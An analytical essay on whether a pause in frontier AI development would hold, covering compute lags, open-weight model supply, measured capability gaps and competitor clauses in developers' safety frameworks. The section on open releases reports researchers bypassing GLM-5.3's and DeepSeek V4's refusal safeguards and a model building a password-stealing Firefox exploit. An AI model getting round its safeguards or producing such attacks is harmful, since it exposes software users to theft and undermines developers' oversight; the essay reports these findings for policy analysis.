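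In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a developer with a large compute budget is the first to reach a new capability. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, after improvements have made training cheaper. By then, the large developer has used the same improvements to advance further. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to discover dangerous capabilities first and others to acquire them later.

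A simple calculation shows how long "afterwards" might be. If a follower has a fraction of the leader's budget, its lag is:

Lag in years = log (leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log (yearly growth in the computing that the follower's budget is worth)

Effective computing here includes the gains from better methods. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget and neither budget grows, a dollar buys 2.8 times as much effective computing each year, and the follower trails by 2.2 years. If both budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, the follower's effective computing grows almost tenfold a year and the lag shrinks to about one year. Faster progress in methods therefore shortens the delay before others reach a capability, but in both cases the leader still has ten times as much effective computing as the follower at any one moment.

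The leader's advantage may even grow, because some improvements work better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To match the quality of a fairly weak transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing, and to match a stronger one it needed 29 times as much. A developer with enough computing to build the stronger model gained almost four times as much from the change. Other improvements, such as a better method of adjusting the weights during training, helped about equally at every scale.

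Efficiency gains that leading companies measure on their own large models may therefore overstate how quickly costs fall for everyone else. In Davidson's hypothetical example, new methods appear three times as efficient when a company tests them on this year's larger run, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's size. He thinks the difference is probably small from one year to the next. A follower that trains at a hundredth of the leader's scale could lose much more of the gain.

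The calculation leaves out distillation and published research, which seem to help followers a great deal. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity, trails closed models by six to seven months in that field. If budgets alone determined the lag, Z.ai would need between a quarter and a third of the leaders' compute to follow so closely. It almost certainly has much less. The barriers thus seem to delay the best-placed outsiders by months rather than years, though they delay developers without strong teams or access to many chips for longer.

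### What OpenAI's falling loss adds

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports pretraining loss at OpenAI going back to GPT-3.5. Improvement accelerated sharply in 2026, which at first sight looks like strong evidence for the performance effect, since OpenAI is a very large developer.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The model assigns a probability to each actual next word or fragment, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the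 correct next word or fragment therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

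Pilz and colleagues' argument is about efficiency, but the published figures do not show how much compute each model used. OpenAI may have found better methods, trained much larger models, or both. For this reason, Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. If larger runs caused most of the fall in loss, it shows what a big budget can buy but is little evidence of whether training has become cheaper.

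According to a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. The record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, part of the steep fall in loss was delayed progress, and one should not expect the new rate to last.

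The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that the test used little data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which makes a pure measurement error less likely. However, the change is less clear in Anthropic's case, and Anthropic used different text.

Broader measures of capability show no similar break in 2026, partly because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection to limiting AI development based on loss alone.

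The faster fall is therefore consistent with the performance effect but only weak evidence for it. It is no evidence either way about the access effect, because all the models belong to one of the richest developers in the world. Testing the access effect would require measuring the loss that smaller developers' models achieve on the same text, and knowing what each model cost to train.

Data on open-weight models come closer to such a test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models with equal pretraining loss and found that their capability still rose over time, at 52 percent of the rate for the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). About half of the progress among these models came from further training and other improvements after pretraining. A developer that cannot afford a better pretraining run can therefore still produce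 a noticeably better model than it could a year earlier, although it has to pay for the additional training.

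## Open-weight models as supply that cannot be withdrawn

Compute and capital limit who can train a strong AI model, but they matter much less to someone who can download one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and keep using them, whatever the developer later decides. A pause agreement therefore can't take back capability that has already been released openly, though open releases alone don't enable anyone to train a better model.

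### What a release supplies

A million people could use copies of an open model's weights at the same time without leaving less for anyone else. Oil, by contrast, can be burned only once, and even the US tin stockpile shrank with every sale. GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

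A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A developer that later joined a pause could stop publishing new models, but its old ones would stay in use.

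Running a model still takes hardware. A server with eight H100 chips has enough memory for GLM-5.3. At the rental price of $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, it would cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. Any number of companies can rent such servers and sell access to the same model at roughly the cost of the computing. For what open models can already do, outside supply is therefore close to unlimited at a constant cost. If members stopped selling something that an open model does equally well, leakage could approach 100 percent, as long as there were enough chips.

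The ability to produce the next model is much scarcer than published weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Other developers can adapt a published model to new uses, study its design or distil it, but to go much further they need data, chips and a skilled team of their own.

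### Who publishes the strongest models, and why

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most capable open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon's Ergo was the most capable American one. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and Amazon published Ergo's on December 1. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at cybersecurity as of October, came out in August. Other Chinese developers of open models include DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. *Red Lines* (2026), from a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with capable open models, so the supply doesn't depend on any single company.

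Giving away an expensive product can make commercial sense. Foreign customers who would not send their data to China can run a Chinese open model on their own machines. Foreign cloud companies then provide the chips, which probably helps Chinese developers considerably when they have trouble buying their own. Chinese local governments also cover some of the cost. Lawfare describes subsidies for AI developers and a computing voucher programme in Beijing. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, the national government has promoted open AI for years to extend its influence abroad.

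Amazon rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on its servers. Most of its American rivals sell access to the model itself, so they have less to gain from free models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* objects that American open releases are irregular and that the leading developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

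### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the capability lag are based on when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Using a general capability index, Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had appeared. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest it will be until the next strong release. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Developers have stronger ones in-house, so open models trail the best existing models by more than his figures.

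The measured gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. On a public science test, it scored 90 percent, close to the 96 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. CAISI had also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made a Chinese model look weak.

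To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 12 times as high (3 to the power of 2.3). If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time, so an eight-month lag can make a large difference in practice.

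AISI tested only hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks without human help. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed closed models by about four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the longer network attacks. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) independently matched the model's hacking skills to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, as AISI had.

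Two other measures use longer-term trends. Mozilla fitted a curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete and estimated a lag of 4.4 months, though it promotes open models and describes its calculation as simplified. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest open models trailed the largest closed ones in training compute by about 15 months. Compute is a poor guide to capability because better methods can make up for less of it, and many developers no longer disclose how much they use.

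The six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag mentioned earlier is Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the lag is measured back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release was probably four or five months.

| Measure | Date | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
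| CAISI, general ability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | Several | 4.4 |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
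| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

A model's lag can vary widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at building web pages. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested its ability to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

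It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its 2026 result was an improvement for open models. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same company, still showed a lag of three months. A lag of three to eight months, depending on the skill and the test, seems a fair summary for 2026.

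A particular skill can improve suddenly even when the lag is steady. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, which was only about two months older (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

### How widely people use open models, and at what price

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. By Mozilla's count, eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. OpenRouter's usage figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so open models' share of the whole market is probably much lower, but it is still substantial. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens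 (words or fragments of words) a day by August. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for its business customers in late March, though the whole market grew in between.

In a survey for Mozilla, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach customers. Free weights can still be expensive to use, and the most common complaint, mentioned by 27 percent, was the cost of computing and infrastructure. Only 17 percent thought the models were not good enough.

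Open models are nevertheless much cheaper than the leading closed models they eventually match. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's tests cost $6.12 a task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. The advantage is smaller against small, cheap closed models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found DeepSeek between 53 percent cheaper and 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

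The Manhattan Institute points out that competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of computing. That cost can rise when chips are scarce. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase Mozilla has recorded for an open model.

Open models have not stopped closed developers from growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year by August. That revenue might have been higher without open competitors, but nobody has a good estimate of by how much. Customers seem to pay extra for work that open models do less well. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional tasks, enough to win about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

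A long pause would put that extra revenue at risk. Suppose a closed developer charges $15 for a task, and four months later an open model can do it equally well for $6. Normally the developer has a better model to sell by then. In a one-year pause it would not, and for the last eight months it might have to cut its price by up to 60 percent or lose customers. A three-month pause would cost it little in this way. Open competition therefore adds to members' losses mainly when a pause lasts longer than open models take to catch up, provided open developers keep improving their models.

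### Whether open releases make limits on closed models pointless

Some critics argue that limits on closed models only drive users to open ones, which have weaker safeguards. The safeguards are indeed weaker. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers at AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4, which refused a few of their hacking tasks but complied when asked again.

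The argument is sound for capabilities that open models already have. It is much weaker against a limit on new capabilities, because an open model that trails the leaders doesn't advance the frontier. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who promotes open models, has argued that open models will always be catching up (Lambert 2026, *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*). If he is right, open releases alone would not push capabilities past a limit that the leading developers observed.

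A capability may be safe only while few people hold it. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year. With ten holders, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is 1 percent. With 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Closed developers may have far stronger models by the time it spreads that widely, but that doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse the older one.

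Governments can monitor and restrict the compute that a business needs to serve millions of customers, but a single attack needs very little. AISI estimates that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 about $1,000 of compute and had it attack the Firefox browser. It built a web page that could read the files and steal the saved passwords of anyone who opened it. Scarce compute would slow an outsider trying to take over members' market, but it would hardly protect against harm that one person can cause.

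The better reply is that the lag gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public about four months later. If defenders need longer than the lag to protect themselves, they are exposed for the difference. With a four-month lag, a defence that takes three months is ready in time, while one that takes nine leaves five months of exposure.

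The Firefox experiment shows why D can be longer than it looks. Mozilla had written and published fixes for the flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. For six recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes. A fix therefore doesn't protect users until they receive it, and publishing it before then can help attackers.

A lag of several months still helps with software, because companies can repair most flaws and deliver the fixes faster. Defenders can also use the open models. If a danger has no practical defence, the lag only postpones the harm. A limit on closed models would then have to take effect before anyone developed the capability, or the agreement would have to cover open releases too.

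Present-day open models are less dangerous than such tests might suggest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in one of ten attempts. Florian Brand, whose essay Lambert recommends, argues that people regularly bypass closed models' safeguards and have caused real harm by doing so, while the risks of open models have remained hypothetical. This is a good reason to improve closed models' safeguards, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a more dangerous model is public and nobody can withdraw it.

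### Whether the supply could shrink

Licences can do little to reduce the open supply. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A stricter licence for its next model could make it less convenient to use by keeping large cloud companies from hosting it, but would not stop a criminal who already had a copy.

Developers could also delay their releases or keep their best models closed. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. A longer delay would give defenders more time, and rising training costs give developers more reason to charge for their models. But the supply has recently grown in the United States with Amazon's release, and Mozilla notes that Washington considered banning open models during the summer and decided against it.

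The Manhattan Institute would go further and make regular open releases a condition of protection from antitrust law, which the leading developers want so that they can cooperate on security. To get it, they would have to publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. If a pause relied on this protection, its members would themselves add to the supply outside the pause, though only with models that had passed the tests.

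China's government has more influence over the supply than any other, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Its officials began discussing restrictions in June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Companies warned that they would lose users abroad if the controls were tight.

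The draft that China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published on October 16 is much milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports, but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry told Xinhua would be approved almost immediately. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad. They would not need one to offer access over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports.

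One part of the draft that could matter more for safety would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. GLM-5.3 can do both, but it is a general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether officials would apply the ban to a similar successor. If they did, China would withhold the capability that most worries other governments while still letting its companies publish models for ordinary work.

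Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, so the new rule has not stopped major releases. But the rule gives the government advance notice of releases and a procedure it could later use to delay or refuse them.

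Even a complete halt to Chinese releases would affect only future models. If nobody else released comparable open models, open models would fall another month behind closed ones every month, and businesses would gradually switch to the better closed models. But the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation would be as good at attacking unpatched software as they were on the day Z.ai released the model.

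## The argument that developers outside a pause would catch up

Published models would stay in use during a pause, but they would not improve by themselves. Critics of a pause worry more about developers that would keep training new ones. They argue that these outsiders would catch up while the members stood still, so the pause would achieve nothing. The argument has five premises:

1. Some developers outside the pause can build models close to the best.
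2. They would not stop.
3. They can keep improving without new models from the leaders to learn from.
4. They would draw level before the pause ended.
5. Their drawing level would defeat the purpose of the pause.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. Someone who thought each premise was 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33 percent.

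### Whether capable outsiders exist and would keep going

In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reports that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead of China in late 2022. Chow writes that the lead then shrank to months, and seemingly to weeks when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026. Raschka's measure later put Moonshot's model about three months behind. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, Dan Wang estimates that US developers lead by six to nine months. On any of these figures, a pause that excluded Chinese developers would leave capable developers outside it.

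Some outsiders could also be American. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Anton Leicht points out that not all of the US industry supports a slowdown.

The best objection to this argument is that Chinese developers depend on chips they cannot freely buy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But barriers to entry have so far delayed the best-placed outsiders by months without keeping them out, so the chip shortage is a better reason to expect outsiders to be slow than to expect there to be none.

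Chinese officials and researchers have said that they would not stop. Leicht and Singer report that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

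Part of the reason is suspicion of American motives. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Some US developers have encouraged this view. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

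These refusals were replies to American essays, though, not to an offer under which the United States would stop too. Scott Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that Washington needs to seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return for its own. Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

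A mutual freeze would still be a poor deal for developers that are behind, because they would have to stay behind. A ceiling on capability might appeal more to China, since its developers could keep improving until they reached the ceiling. The second premise looks right for a pause by US companies alone, but nobody has yet tested it for a reciprocal pause.

### Whether outsiders need the leaders' advances

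Chinese developers have improved partly through their own work. Chow credits both their algorithmic improvements and a strategy of "fast following". Some now train large models on Chinese chips. Much of the recent gain in training efficiency came from public methods and data, which would remain available during a pause.

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 gives two other reasons why Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, according to The Decoder. They get US computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centers, and they distil US models. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls, so it had reason to stress copying. But if it is right, the case against a pause is weaker, because developers who rely on copying would eventually have nothing new to copy once the leaders stopped producing better models.

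Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calculates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That advantage should make the US lead keep growing, but the average lag of open models held steady in the first half of 2026. As a rough estimate, if Chinese developers' own research runs at about 53 percent of the American pace (1/1.9), the other 47 percent of their progress presumably comes from copying and published research.

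This estimate is no more reliable than the 1.9, which is a guess about how well research divides among more computers. The lag also covers open models from every country, not just China. Still, the estimate suggests that Chinese developers could keep making progress without the leaders, but perhaps only half as fast.

### How long a lead lasts

In a simple model, the members of a pause lead outsiders by G months and stop for T months. Outsiders meanwhile move at r times their normal pace, which is the pace that would keep the lead constant if nobody paused.

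Lead left, in months = G − rT

Members who lead by 8 months and pause for 6 still lead by 2 months at the end if outsiders keep their normal pace (r = 1), or by 5 months if outsiders slow to half that pace (r = 0.5). A negative result means that outsiders have overtaken the members.

Outsiders draw level after G/r months. The table gives that time for three starting leads within the range of measured lags.

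| Starting lead | Outsiders at half pace (r = 0.5) | Normal pace (r = 1) | One and a half times normal (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |

A three-month pause is fairly safe for the members in most of these cases, and a two-year pause is safe in none of them. Whether a pause of six months to a year is safe depends on G and r. People who disagree about whether outsiders would catch up are therefore often assuming pauses of different lengths.

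Most of the 2026 proposals would slow development without halting it. If members continue at a fraction m of their normal pace, their remaining lead is G − (r − m)T. If members move at half pace (m = 0.5) and outsiders at their normal pace, an 8-month lead falls to 5 months after half a year and disappears after 16 months.

Ordinary safety measures reduce the lead far less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That estimate looks low for the most demanding measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models increases its compute use by about 20 percent. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a 20 percent overhead would slow research by about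 a tenth. At that rate, outsiders would gain one month in every ten, and an 8-month lead would last more than six years.

### Whether outsiders would slow down or speed up

When members pause, outsiders can still copy existing models, so copying slows gradually as the gap closes and less remains to learn. Suppose outsiders get half of their normal progress from their own work and half from copying, and that the copied half shrinks in proportion to the remaining lead. If they started 8 months behind, they would still be about 3 months behind after a six-month pause. They would catch up after about 11 months of pause, compared with 8 if they kept up their normal pace. After that, they would have nobody to copy and would advance at half their normal pace.

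Members could slow outsiders further by protecting their models. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in restricted regions such as China from using its models. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give US developers time to secure their model weights and research secrets against foreign spies. If China stole the best US model, the US could lose its lead at once, whatever the value of r. Such a theft can also happen without a pause, so the risk is more a reason to improve security than a reason not to pause.

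Outsiders could instead speed up if staff, money and customers moved to them. Wang writes that US developers attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and access to more compute. Researchers who want to build the most capable models might leave a company that had stopped building them. Others leave because their employer is moving too fast. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

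Extra money would help a Chinese developer less than an oil company or a tin mine, because export controls limit the chips the developer can buy. An American developer outside the pause would not face that limit. It could hire the members' researchers, take over their customers and rent any computing capacity they no longer needed. By contrast, an oil company that wanted to profit from an OPEC cut had to find and drill its own fields.

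Automated research might also raise r. If outsiders can use each improved model to help build the next, their pace increases during the pause. They would need compute for this too, so the effect is again likely to be stronger for an American outsider than for a Chinese one.

For Chinese developers, r seems most likely to be between 0.5 and 1 in a pause of several months. For a large American developer that refused to join, an r above 1 is quite possible. An American outsider could close the gap faster than a Chinese one and may also start from a smaller gap, although much of the public debate is about China.

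### Whether catching up would defeat the purpose

People who fear that China would catch up usually think losing the lead would be disastrous. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover. During the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles, but better AI helps build still better AI, so the leader would keep pulling away.

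The claim that a lead in AI protects itself does not fit recent history very well, since China has reduced an American lead of three years to several months. Brose could reply that self-improvement has only just begun, so the past is a poor guide. That is possible, but then the United States, which is ahead as self-improvement begins, should also be hard to catch.

Others doubt that a small lead in models matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas, while all countries share the danger of AI going rogue. Parrack considers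 the roughly nine-to-one American advantage in compute more important than a few months' lead in research. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

A pause may instead be meant to prevent an accident or loss of control. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects from such a pause, "we still face almost as much risk". This is plausible if the danger comes from a single very capable model, whoever builds it. But Leicht's argument leaves out the delay that a pause produces even when outsiders overtake the members.

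Suppose the members lead by 8 months and pause for 12, while outsiders keep their normal pace. When the pause ends, the outsiders are 4 months ahead. The best model in the world is then 4 months of progress past where the members stopped, rather than the 12 months it would have been without the pause. The world has gained 8 months to prepare for more dangerous models, but the members have lost their lead.

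A pause can therefore gain time even if the developers who pause lose their lead. That time is less valuable if the outsiders who overtake them have weaker safeguards, and the risk also depends on how many independent developers there are.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The leading US developers include a form of the catch-up argument in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and the safeguards it will apply when a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

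In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

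In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. On August 18, the company said it was rewriting the document because many of the dangers in it had been theoretical when it was written and had since become real. On September 1, it was still applying the existing framework, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

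Anthropic made a bigger change to its rules. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dating back to 2023, committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor, explained that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

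The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

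Anthropic's policy contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. Under the first, Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Under the second, Anthropic will delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

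In the model above, the promise to delay lasts until G − rT falls below whatever Anthropic considers significant. The clause doesn't specify a number of months. It also applies to every competitor, so progress at OpenAI or Google could end the promise long before a Chinese developer drew level. Anthropic has promised no delay if it is not clearly ahead and some competitors have weak safeguards, which is the situation a developer would face during a pause that outsiders ignored. It does say it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

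GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust provide one check on this freedom. Both must approve if the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledges that the company had always reserved the right to change its policy, but concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent".

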